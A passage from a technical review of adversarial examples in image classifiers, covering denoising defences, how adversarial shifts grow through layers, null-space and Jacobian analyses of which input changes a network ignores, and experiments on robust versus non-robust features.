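| Cleaned by a U-net | 0.0164 | 13.8% |
| Cleaned by a plain autoencoder | 0.0360 | 36.7% |

The U-net, a design that preserves fine detail, removed more than 60% of the noise, yet accuracy fell slightly. The autoencoder left more than twice as much noise as the U-net but did much better on attacked pictures. However, it reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures to 58.3%, compared with 76.7% without a denoiser.

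To explain this, the researchers measured the relative size of the shift at each layer l:

E_l = ‖f_l(altered picture) − f_l(original)‖ / ‖f_l(original)‖

Here f_l is the layer's activation and the bars denote the sum of its entries' absolute values. Liao and colleagues averaged the results over 30 attacked pictures. The noise left by the U-net began well below the original attack but grew from layer to layer, and by the top of the network it was nearly as large as the shift from the uncleaned attack. They called this growth the error amplification effect. The shift from the leftover noise was also much larger than the shift from random Gaussian noise. The paper's text does not give the strength of the random noise, so it is hard to tell how much of that difference comes from the direction of the adversarial change and how much from its initial size.

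They then trained the U-net to match the classifier's activations instead of the pixels. The version that matched the logits raised accuracy under the same attacks to 69.2% and scored 76.2% on unaltered pictures. It also reduced the shift at the final layer to about the level caused by random noise. Its cleaned pictures had more pixel noise than the attacked ones, because the denoiser removed part of the harmful change but added a good deal of other noise that did little harm. A related version won a 2017 defence competition with 107 teams.

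The attacks in these experiments were designed without considering the denoiser. Four months later, Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together and reduced accuracy to 0% with a budget of only 4/255. The denoiser and classifier form one longer network, and an attacker can look for changes that grow inside it too. The earlier measurements of error amplification still hold, since they describe images made to fool the classifier alone.

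E_l also measures only size. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space*, came closer to measuring the effect on the decision. They multiplied the activations of the last convolutional layer by the weights of the predicted class and measured how far an attack moved the result. On CIFAR-10, this distance and the share of pictures that fooled the network rose together under three attacks. The measure gives little weight to entries that hardly affect the predicted class's logit, but it does not show whether each change raises or lowers that logit. It also leaves out the weights of the competing class, so it still does not measure the margin.

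### Denoising inside the network

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, moved the cleaning into the classifier. They plotted activations from the middle of a ResNet as maps of the picture. For ordinary pictures the strong activations mostly fell on the object, whereas for attacked ones they also appeared in irrelevant parts of the background. The team added four denoising blocks to a ResNet with 152 layers, spaced through the network. Each block has three steps:

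1. At every location i, replace the activation x_i with a weighted average of the activations at all locations, Σ_j f(x_i, x_j) x_j / Σ_j f(x_i, x_j), where f is larger for locations with similar activations. Noise that differs between similar locations tends to average out.
2. Pass the result through a small learned layer that recombines the numbers at each location.
3. Add this to the block's input, so that details lost in the averaging can survive.

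The researchers trained the whole network adversarially, using 30-step PGD with a budget of 16/256. At test time the attacker could use gradients through the blocks, which made this a much fairer test than the earlier denoiser's.

| ImageNet network | Accuracy, 10 PGD steps | Accuracy, 2,000 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| Adversarial training and denoising blocks | 55.7% | 42.6% |

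The best earlier result under the 10-step attack was 27.9%. Large-scale adversarial training and a different network account for 24.6 of the 27.8 percentage points of improvement, and the blocks account for the other 3.2. The attacks aimed at one randomly chosen wrong class per picture, which is harder than causing just any error, so these figures are probably higher than the network's accuracy would be under an attack that accepted any wrong class.

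Blocks with the averaging step did better than blocks without it that had the same number of weights, so the improvement doesn't come only from having more weights to train. It is less certain that the averaging works by removing adversarial noise. In the adversarially trained networks, the blocks raised accuracy on unaltered pictures from 62.3% to 65.3%, nearly as much as they raised it under attack, so they may have made adversarial training more effective in general. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure the noise reliably, because adding a block tends to change the size of all the activations. Their evidence that noise grows inside the network is therefore visual, and their evidence for the blocks is the change in accuracy under attack.

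### Early layers or late ones

The size of the shift may not grow steadily or show where the damage occurs. In *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs*, Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019) measured the shift's size and direction separately in five convolutional networks. Its size stayed small through the convolutional layers and jumped at the last layer. Its direction relative to the original activation, measured by cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity), changed earlier. In three networks the cosine distance rose gradually through the convolutional layers, and in the other two it rose, fell and rose again.

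Part of the jump in size may come from how they measured it. They divided the length of the shift by the number of entries in the layer, whereas Liao and colleagues had divided it by the size of the activation. A shift of length 10 therefore scores 0.0001 in a layer with 100,000 entries and 0.05 in a layer with 200, and the last layer is usually much smaller than the convolutional ones. Cosine distance can be small even when the class changes, as the worked example showed. In four of the five networks, it was almost zero at the logits, although the most damaging attack had reduced accuracy to about a third.

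More recent work has extended these measurements to vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and keep a separate activation for each patch. They also keep one more activation, the class token, from which the last layer computes the logits. Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, followed 500 attacked ImageNet pictures through a transformer with 12 layers. By cosine similarity, the class tokens of the original and attacked pictures were close in the first three layers, drifted apart over the next six and separated sharply in the last three. The attack searched for a picture whose final activation resembled that of another picture, so it required a large change at the end but did not determine how early the drift would begin.

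The same team also estimated each neuron's influence on the output by multiplying its activation by its gradient. They selected the top 2% of neurons for each picture and counted how many were important only when the picture was attacked. This share was low in the first three layers, peaked at 60 to 70% in the late layers, and fell again at the very end. This method comes closer to measuring the effect on the decision, and it also points to the later layers.

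Two other studies from 2025 found similar results in convolutional networks. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) used cosine similarity to compare each picture's activations with the average for its class. The activations of ordinary pictures moved closer to that average from layer to layer, while those of attacked pictures diverged from this path. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In a ResNet-18, PGD increased the number of active directions by 10 to 40% in most of the network but by 180% in the last group of layers. The paper attributes this to overlap between the directions. The one-step attack produced almost no increase in the last group.

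Retraining experiments suggest that vulnerability to adversarial examples comes mainly from the early layers. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, divided several networks into six groups of layers. They took an ordinary network, reset some of the groups, and retrained only those with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, retraining the early groups made the network robust, but retraining the late ones did not. In a ResNet-18, most of the benefit came from the first seven layers. When they started with a robust network and retrained its first two groups on unaltered pictures, it lost its robustness, though its accuracy on unaltered pictures hardly changed. On ImageNet the middle groups mattered as well, but Siddiqui and Breuel tested only one network there and used a one-step form of adversarial training that needs less computation.

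These conclusions are compatible with a shift that grows in the late layers, because they rest on robust accuracy and not on the shift's size or direction. A small shift in the early layers can already contain the harmful part, which later layers then enlarge. Retrained early layers can learn to block a change before it grows, whereas late layers trained on their own still receive whatever the early layers pass on. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't prove that early layers cause the problem, since retrained early layers might be compensating for overly sensitive later ones.

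There is some evidence that intervening in early layers also works best in transformers. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) added random noise to the activations of a vision transformer and found that adding it in one of the first three layers helped more than adding it in a later layer. Some of the benefit may come from a weaker attack, since random noise can also make an attacker's gradients less accurate.

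In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) applied the network's final classifier to the class token at every layer to find out which class it favoured there. Despite the title, they trained on blurred and noisy pictures, not on adversarial examples. After training on strongly blurred pictures, accuracy on new blurred pictures rose from 64.9% to 75.3%, and the correct class became the top prediction at an earlier layer. The probability of the correct class rose above its value in the original network only in the middle to late layers. Although the network became more robust to blur, the similarity between its activations for sharp and blurred pictures, measured with sparse autoencoders near the end of the network, hardly changed.

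An attacker can also choose which layer to disturb. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) compared equally faint image changes that targeted the activations of different layers in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. Classification suffered most when the changes targeted the last layer and least when they targeted the middle layers. The paper does not explain why, but much of the shift produced in the middle layers may lie in directions that do not affect the later layers' output.

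## Splitting a change into a part the network ignores and a part it uses

A linear layer that turns three numbers into two must give the same output for many different inputs. Some changes to its input therefore have no effect on anything that follows, however large they are. In *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) use this fact to split any change to a linear layer's input into a part that has no effect and a part that produces the whole effect.

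If the input to a linear layer with weight matrix A changes by δ, the output changes by Aδ, so the change has no effect exactly when Aδ = 0. The changes that satisfy this equation form the null space of A, which has n − r dimensions if the layer has n inputs and A has r linearly independent rows (its rank). Multiplying such a change by 1,000 still leaves the output the same, because A(1000δ) = 1000Aδ = 0. The null space is also the same for every input image, because the equation depends only on A and δ.

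For example, if a layer has three inputs and two outputs, and A has the rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), then A has rank 2 and its null space has one dimension. The null space consists of the multiples of (1, −1, 1), since both rows give zero for that change. If the input changes by (3, −2, 1), the dot product of that change with (1, −1, 1) is 6. Dividing by the squared length of (1, −1, 1), which is 3, gives 2, so the ignored part is 2 × (1, −1, 1).

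| | Change to the input | Squared length | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole change | (3, −2, 1) | 14 | (1, −1) |
| Ignored part | (2, −2, 2) | 12 | (0, 0) |
| Remaining part | (1, 0, −1) | 2 | (1, −1) |

The ignored part makes up 12/14 of the squared length but has no effect on the output. Adding any other multiple of (1, −1, 1) to the remaining part would give the same output, so infinitely many changes have this effect, and (1, 0, −1) is the shortest of them. Chen and colleagues conclude that the size of a perturbation does not determine whether an attack succeeds. That is true of the whole perturbation, but the size of the remaining part still matters.

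Real attacks usually contain an ignored part, although the gradient doesn't. The gradient at the layer's input is a combination of the rows of A, which are perpendicular to the null space, but PGD uses only the gradient's signs. If the gradient is (1, 2, 1), the sum of the two rows, then its sign vector is (1, 1, 1), which contains an ignored part equal to a third of (1, −1, 1). Removing that part leaves (2/3, 4/3, 2/3), which is shorter in the L2 norm but has a larger maximum entry. That entry exceeds an L-infinity budget of 1, so the ignored part can help an attacker stay within the budget even though it has no effect on the output.

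### ReLU and pooling

When a ReLU follows the layer, the part of a change that the network ignores depends on the picture. Suppose the layer's two outputs for some picture are (2, −3), which the ReLU turns into (2, 0). The change in the table adds (1, −1) to the outputs, making them (3, −4), which the ReLU turns into (3, 0). The ReLU has passed on the first component of the effect and erased the second. For another picture, with outputs (2, 3), the same change gives (3, 2). The ReLU leaves both of these pairs unchanged, so it passes on both components of the effect.

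Whether the ReLU ignores a change also depends on the size of the change. Adding t to the third input raises the layer's second output by t. For the picture with outputs (2, −3), the ReLU still turns the second output into 0 until t exceeds 3, after which it gives t − 3. Lowering the third input by any amount has no effect. In general, Chen and colleagues show that a ReLU ignores a change if it leaves every positive number as it was and raises no other number above zero.

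They work out the corresponding rules for several other common steps:

- Average pooling replaces each small block of numbers with its average, so it ignores changes that add up to zero within every block. This is the same for all pictures.
- Max pooling keeps only the largest number in each block. It ignores any change that leaves that maximum the same, which again depends on the picture.
- Softmax, which converts logits into probabilities, ignores a constant added to every logit.
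- Sigmoid, tanh and leaky ReLU give different outputs for different inputs, so they ignore nothing.

In a network that runs its layers one after another, a change to a picture leaves the final output identical only if some layer removes whatever remains of the change. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry an activation around a layer and add it back later, so a change that the layer ignores can still reach the output. When Chen and colleagues tested changes to activations in the middle of a ResNet, they removed the skip connections around the layers involved.

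Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a definition that covers all these cases in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Let ψ be the function the network computes from some layer onwards, and let X be a set of activations at that layer. The behavioural null space is the set of changes v for which ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X. Whether a change belongs to this space depends on X. In the ReLU example, adding 1 to the third input is in the null space if X contains only the activations for the picture with outputs (2, −3), but not if X also contains those for the picture with outputs (2, 3).

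The researchers study experiments that edit a network's activations to find out what those activations represent. Such edits often produce activations that no real input would, and the researchers argue that whether this undermines a conclusion depends on the claim. The change (2, −2, 2) is harmless for a claim about the layer's outputs but not for a claim about a single weight, because it changes two of the products in each sum by 2 and −2 before those changes cancel.

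### Output error on CIFAR-10

The standard first layer of a ResNet-50 turns the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture into 16,384, which normally leaves no null space. To create one, Chen and colleagues inserted a first layer with only 2,560 outputs, which has a 512-dimensional null space. Their experiment shows what happens when a network has a null space at the pixels, but it doesn't show that every network has one.

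Some vision transformers have a null space, a set of input changes that the network ignores, without any modification. These networks begin by applying the same linear layer to every patch of the picture. In *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024) computed the null space of that layer for eight pretrained models. With patches of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 numbers), the base-size model reduces each patch to 768 numbers and so ignores 2,304 dimensions. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the base model ignores only 2 dimensions and the large model ignores none.

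To choose a harmless change, Chen and colleagues ran twenty steps of PGD with the usual budget, kept only the part of the result in the null space and scaled it to the desired size. For layers without a null space, they also tested what they call the least harmful change, the direction in which Aδ is shortest for a δ of given length. The table shows the root mean squared difference between the network's outputs for original and changed pictures, for ε = 8/255.

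| Change | ε | 4ε | 8ε | 32ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.12 | 0.81 | 1.79 | 5.00 |
| Adversarial | 6.20 | 5.54 | 5.61 | 11.27 |
| Least harmful | 0.0003 | 0.0013 | 0.0027 | 0.0105 |
| Harmless | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The figures in the last row are rounding errors. A change of 32ε is as large as the entire range of a pixel value, and accuracy stayed the same even at 256ε. The adversarial change at ε moved the outputs more than Gaussian noise 32 times as large.

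The null space cannot explain that last difference, because it has only 512 of the 3,072 dimensions. On average, a sixth of the noise's squared length falls into it, and the rest passes through the first layer. Explaining why noise has so little effect requires looking at how strongly the network responds to each of the other directions.

"Harmless" in this table means that the output is identical, which is much stricter than an unchanged class. Chen and colleagues call everything outside the null space harmful. A shift must have a part outside the null space to change the class, but that part may also leave the class unchanged. If the two outputs in the worked example are the logits of two classes, the remaining part, (1, 0, −1), raises the first logit by 1 and lowers the second by 1. For a picture with logits (5, 1), the result is (6, 0), so the class stays the same and its lead grows from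 4 to 6. For a picture with logits (1, 2), the result is (2, 1), and the class changes.

### Ranking the directions that have an effect

For a whole network, the table of weights A gives way to the Jacobian J, which lists how fast each output changes with each input at the current picture. For a small change δ, the output changes by about Jδ. The singular value decomposition of J supplies a set of perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂, … and a factor σ for each, ordered from largest to smallest. A small step along vᵢ changes the output by σᵢ times the step's length. For any small change,

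‖Jδ‖² ≈ the squared length of the change in the output, and ‖Jδ‖² = Σ σᵢ² (vᵢ · δ)²

The null space consists of the directions with a factor of zero, so the exact split is a special case of this ranking. The layer in the worked example has these three directions:

| Direction | Factor σ |
|---|---|
| (1, 2, 1) | √3, or about 1.73 |
| (1, 0, −1) | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1) | 0 |

For the picture with outputs (2, −3), adding the ReLU leaves (1, 1, 0) as the only nonzero row of the Jacobian, because the second output stays at zero under small changes. The Jacobian then multiplies changes along (1, 1, 0) by √2 and changes perpendicular to it by zero.

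Several papers express the same ranking through the Fisher information matrix, which comes from statistics. It measures how well an observer who sees only a model's noisy response r could detect a small change in the input x:

F = E[ (∇ log p(r | x)) (∇ log p(r | x))ᵀ ]

Here p(r | x) is the probability of the response r given x, ∇ is the gradient with respect to x, and E is the average over responses. If the response is the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance 1 on every entry, F is JᵀJ. Its eigenvectors are the directions vᵢ and its eigenvalues are σᵢ². *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's sensitivity to a change δ as √(δᵀFδ), which equals ‖Jδ‖ when F = JᵀJ.

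A classifier's output is itself a set of probabilities, so no added noise is necessary. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, use

F = Σ pᵢ gᵢ gᵢᵀ

where pᵢ is the probability of class i and gᵢ is the gradient of −log pᵢ with respect to the pixels. For a small change, ½ δᵀFδ approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much a set of probabilities has changed. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is therefore the direction in which a small step disturbs the probabilities most. It doesn't come with a sign, and one of the two ways along it may make the network more confident in the right class, so the attacker picks the one that raises the loss.

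With two classes, the formula reduces to F = p(1 − p) w wᵀ, where w is the gradient of the margin. The top direction is then w, and its eigenvalue is p(1 − p) times the squared length of w. This eigenvalue is large when the two classes are almost equally likely and the margin changes quickly. Under the same conditions, the distance to a class change is short.

Zhao and colleagues found this relationship in practice on 800 pictures from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The smallest change that flipped the class shrank roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue. Attacking along the top eigenvector also worked slightly better than attacking along the plain gradient. The average L2 length needed to change the class was 1.80 instead of 2.11 on MNIST, 1.06 instead of 1.11 on CIFAR-10 and 0.47 instead of 0.48 on ImageNet.

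For a classifier with k classes, F has at most k − 1 eigenvalues above zero, because the probabilities must sum to 1. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so at most nine of the 3,072 directions affect the probabilities when the change is sufficiently small. A random change has on average 0.3% of its squared length in those nine directions, while an attacker can put all of it there. This accounts for much of the difference in effect between random noise and an attack, at least when the changes are small.

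The proportions are similar in language models. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) applies the null-space split to the last layer of models answering four-choice questions and finds that at most four dimensions, out of 2,047 to 4,095, affect which answer they choose. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 86 to 94% of a random change to activations earlier in the network falls in the null space of the local Jacobian.

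The Jacobian differs from picture to picture, but its top directions seem to have much in common. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) used generalised singular vectors of hidden-layer Jacobians to build a single change to add to every picture. They built it from only 64 pictures, and it fooled networks on more than 60% of 50,000 pictures.

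### Testing the ranking on people

Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, used the ranking to test whether models of vision respond to the same changes as people. If a model's noisy responses were all that a person had to go on, the smallest visible change along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ would be at least

β / √λ

where β depends on the amount of noise. A model thus predicts that changes along its top eigenvector are the easiest to see and changes along its bottom one the hardest. The researchers call these two changes eigen-distortions.

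F is too large to store for a real picture, but its product with a given change is easy to compute. The researchers started with random noise, multiplied it by F, rescaled the result to length 1, and repeated these steps until the result stopped changing. This gave the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. To find the one with the smallest, they subtracted the largest eigenvalue from the diagonal of F and repeated the procedure.

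They then showed volunteers an original photograph and a distorted copy in random order, for one second each, and asked which looked more distorted. From 120 trials per distortion at varying strengths, they estimated a threshold, the strength at which a person chose correctly 75% of the time. To score a model, they divided the threshold for its bottom direction by the threshold for its top one, took the logarithm, and averaged the results. A high score means that people also found changes in the bottom direction much harder to see than changes in the top one.

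Ten people took the test with distortions from six layers of VGG16, a network trained to recognise objects. The early layers predicted human sensitivity better than the later ones. Distortions along a layer's top directions should be easy to see, and those from the later layers were easier to see than those from the early layers. But the same was generally true of distortions along the bottom directions, which should be hard to see because the layers nearly ignore them.

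A second test, with 19 people, compared models fitted to human ratings of distorted pictures. On held-out ratings, a generic four-layer network with 436,908 parameters reached a correlation of 0.86, a 12-parameter model of an early stage of human vision reached 0.82, and a simplified version of that model reached 0.74. On the eigen-distortions, the generic network did worst, clearly behind even the simplified version. Ordinary test pictures had mostly missed the directions in which the generic network differs from people, much as average similarity scores miss adversarial changes.

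Testing only the two extreme directions can miss differences between models. Feather and colleagues point out that two models may share these directions and differ in all the others, so they instead search for a pair of distortions for which a set of models differs most in relative sensitivity. In their test on four models of early vision, relative sensitivity varied widely between models for such a pair but hardly at all for random distortions.

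### Training on changes a network nearly ignores

If robustness means ignoring the right changes, one might make a network more robust by enlarging the set it ignores. Liu and colleagues tried this with vision transformers. Beyond the first layer a transformer is not linear, so they replaced the exact null space with an approximate one. It contains every change v to the patch activations for which the network's output probabilities move by no more than a tolerance on average over the pictures:

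average of ‖f(u + v) − f(u)‖ ≤ tolerance

They found such changes by gradient descent, using the pictures to reduce v's effect on the logits, with a penalty to keep v from shrinking to zero. The resulting changes had little effect on predictions over a range of sizes. Shuffling the entries of v, which keeps its length but changes its direction, made the predictions much worse.

For training, they started with a large random v and reduced its effect until it just met the tolerance of 0.03. They added v to the activations, trained the network to still classify the pictures correctly, and computed a new v every 40 steps. One pass through ImageNet raised a small transformer's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 74.2% to 77.5%. The table gives the model's accuracy under the one-step attack and on sketches of the same kinds of object.

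| Fine-tuning | One-step attack | Sketches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 14.3% |
| Random noise | 23.2% | 14.8% |
| Approximate null-space noise | 26.0% | 25.7% |
| Adversarial training | 39.4% | 21.4% |

The null-space noise clearly helped with sketches. Against the one-step attack, it improved accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, but random noise alone improved it by 9.4, and adversarial training did far better than either. Under a stronger attack, null-space noise raised accuracy only from 4.6% to 9.4%. A larger transformer that had already gone through a form of adversarial training gained 0.2 points under the one-step attack.

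The ranking would lead us to expect these results, because the method trains the network on directions it already hardly responds to, while an attacker uses the ones it responds to most. Liu and colleagues report that the size of v within the tolerance grew during training, along with the robustness scores, and take this as informal evidence that a larger approximate null space makes the network more robust. Both increases could also result from the extra training itself.

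### Where a local ranking fails

The Jacobian and the Fisher matrix describe a network at one picture. At the picture with outputs (2, −3), raising the third input is in the null space of both, even though raising it by more than 3 changes the ReLU's output. Liu and colleagues used larger changes to find an approximate null space, but even that behaves like a true one only for changes within a limited range of sizes.

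Networks with smooth steps have the same problem because the ignored directions turn as the input moves. Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel (2022), in *Canonical foliations of neural networks*, study the surfaces along which a network's output stays constant. For a small network that computes OR (is at least one of two inputs 1?), these are nearly straight lines. For XOR (is exactly one of them 1?), they are strongly curved, so a straight step in an ignored direction soon leaves the line and changes the output. The Jacobian is zero at a point near the centre of the XOR square, so every direction there is ranked as harmless, although a large enough step towards a corner changes the answer.

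To measure how much curvature matters, the researchers compared two attacks with the same L2 budget. One spends the whole budget along the top eigenvector at the original picture. The other spends part of it, recomputes the matrix at the new point and spends the rest along the new top eigenvector. On MNIST, with budgets of up to 10, the comparison had three ranges:

- For small budgets the two attacks did about equally well, because the surfaces are almost flat over such short distances.
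- For medium budgets the two-step attack fooled the network clearly more often.
- For large budgets the advantage shrank again, since two straight steps are also too crude an approximation over that distance.

PGD handles curvature similarly, by recomputing the gradient at each of its many small steps. This is enough for an attacker, who needs only one change that alters the class, but not for a defender, who has to rule out every such change.

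## Activations that help predict the class but are easily changed

An attacker changes the network's classification by moving a picture along the few directions to which the network responds most strongly, and people can barely see the change. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that this sensitivity is often a result of successful learning rather than a mistake. On their account, photographs contain faint patterns that help to predict the class. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps, and an attacker can reverse the faint ones with a small change.

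### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues start with a problem that has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns a picture x into a number, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. It is useful if it correlates with the class, which means that for some ρ > 0

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over all pictures and their classes. It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the class after the worst change δ that the budget permits, which means that for some γ > 0

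E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A non-robust feature, in their sense, is useful but not robustly useful.

The difference is easy to calculate when f is a weighted sum of pixel values. With an L-infinity limit of ε, an attacker can lower y · f(x) by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, as in the earlier single-neuron calculation. If ε is 0.03, a feature with a correlation of 0.5 and absolute weights that add up to 5 keeps a correlation of 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 under attack. A feature with a correlation of 0.8 and absolute weights that add up to 50 drops to 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.7, which points to the wrong class. Ordinary training favours the second feature because it calculates the loss only on unaltered pictures. Adversarial training calculates the loss after the attack, which discourages the network from using the second feature.

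The researchers treat the entries of a deep network's activation before the last layer as the features, since the last layer adds them up to determine the class. A harmful shift reverses enough of these entries to change the sum.

They also analysed a simplified problem in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points, one centred at μ and the other at −μ, with the same covariance Σ. The best ordinary classifier weights each independent direction by its mean divided by its variance. Training against L2 changes finds the same means but replaces Σ with

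Σ_r = ½Σ + I/λ + √( Σ/λ + ¼Σ² )

where I is the identity matrix and λ falls as the budget grows. (The result is for a slightly relaxed version of the problem.) For example, let one direction have means of ±1 and a variance of 1, and another have means of ±0.1 and a variance of 0.01. Both separate the classes equally well, but a much smaller change reverses the second. With 1/λ set to 0.25, the formula gives the following classifiers.

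| Training | Weight on first direction | Weight on second direction | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, changes of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 10 | 92% | 2% |
| Robust | 0.69 | 0.33 | 85% | 69% |

The robust classifier loses some accuracy on unaltered points because it makes little use of a direction that really does predict the class.

### A training set built from a robust network's activations

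If networks are vulnerable because the data contain non-robust features, removing those features from the training pictures should make an ordinary network more robust. Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. For CIFAR-10 they proceeded as follows:

1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially with an L2 budget of 0.5.
2. Record its activation before the last layer for a training picture x.
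3. Take an unrelated training picture and adjust its pixels by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, until it produces nearly the same activation as x.
4. Give the result the label of x.

The new picture contains the features of x that the robust network uses. If the adjustment leaves its other features unchanged, they come from the unrelated picture and so don't predict the label. As a control, the researchers built a second set the same way from an ordinary network's activations. They then trained new networks on each set, without adversarial training, and tested them on the normal test pictures.

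| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, pictures from robust activations | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, pictures from ordinary activations | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training pictures raised accuracy at the smaller budget from 4.5% to 48.2%. Accuracy also rose when the new network had a different design from the one used as a filter, so the pictures don't merely encode that network's weights. Adversarial training on the original pictures still did much better at both budgets, so the filter does not transfer all of the robustness.

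### Learning from wrong labels

The same team's better-known experiment tests whether the attacks contain information about the classes. The researchers took each CIFAR-10 training picture, chose a wrong class, and used 100 steps of PGD with an L2 budget of 0.5 to make an ordinary network output that class. They then labeled the altered picture with that class, so every label in the new set looks wrong to a person.

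They made two versions of the training set. In the random-label set, they drew each wrong class at random. In the next-class set, they always used the next class in CIFAR-10's numbering, so that cats became "deer" and deer became "dogs". They trained new networks on each set in the ordinary way and tested them on unaltered pictures with the correct labels. They repeated the experiment on a simplified ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects.

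| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next-class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of about 10%. The next-class result is more informative. In that training set, every picture labeled "deer" shows a cat, plus a faint pattern that made the first network output "deer". A new network can learn to associate the label with either the cat shapes or the faint pattern. If it learns the shapes, it will call a real deer a "dog", because the training set labeled deer as "dog". It can classify a real deer correctly only if real deer share something with the faint pattern. The accuracy of 43.7% therefore suggests that the attack had moved the pictures, and the first network's activations, in directions that distinguish real deer from other animals.

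This would also explain Szegedy and colleagues' finding that attacks transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same non-robust features, so a change that reverses those features makes all of these networks misclassify the input. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the next-class set, and attacks made against the original ResNet-50 succeeded most often on the designs that had learned most from that set.

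### Leaked features, distillation and bugs

The online journal *Distill* published six comments on these experiments in August 2019, along with the researchers' replies. Three of the comments are about whether the wrong labels work for some other reason.

The attack may also change robust features slightly. In the random-label set, a picture's visible content is unrelated to its label, so even a tiny change in the visible features could help predict the label. Goh (2019) measured this in *Robust Feature Leakage* with a simple classifier restricted to ten provably robust features. Trained on the random-label set, it reached 23.5% accuracy on normal test pictures, so part of the 63.3% may come from robust features. Trained on the next-class set, it reached only 6.8%, worse than guessing, because the visible features in that set point to the wrong class, as intended. Goh concluded that non-robust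 features plausibly account for most of the accuracy of networks trained on the next-class set.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) obtained a similar result without altering any pictures. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, used it to label the training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on this set with its wrong labels reached 49.7%. Wallace attributes both results to distillation, in which a new network uses an old one's outputs to recover what the old one learned. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply that this restates their own hypothesis. A half-trained network might label a horse on grass "frog" because green backgrounds often go with frogs, and a network that learns from this mistake has learned something true about frogs. The reply seems right, if incomplete.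 In the next-class set the labels follow a fixed rule, so only the alterations can contain what the first network had learned, and that knowledge must hold for real pictures if it helps on the test set.

The most serious challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who constructed attacks that contain almost no such information. Ordinary PGD towards a wrong class lowers the target network's loss on that class. Nakkiran added a second term and lowered the sum:

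loss of the target network on the wrong class + average loss of ten other networks on the right class

The resulting changes make the target network misclassify images that the other ten networks still classify correctly. With the usual budget of 8/255, these changes had the following effects on CIFAR-10.

| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
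| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy after training on a next-class set, true classes | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| The same, counting the next class as correct | 40.4% | 75.9% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's version of the next-class set learned to match the visible shapes to their wrong labels, and learned almost nothing from the alterations. Harmful shifts can therefore be features or bugs, depending on how the attacker looks for them. Even with ordinary PGD, the new network learned more from the shapes than from the alterations in this test, though with an L2 attack it learned more from the alterations (33.2%) than from the shapes (27.3%).

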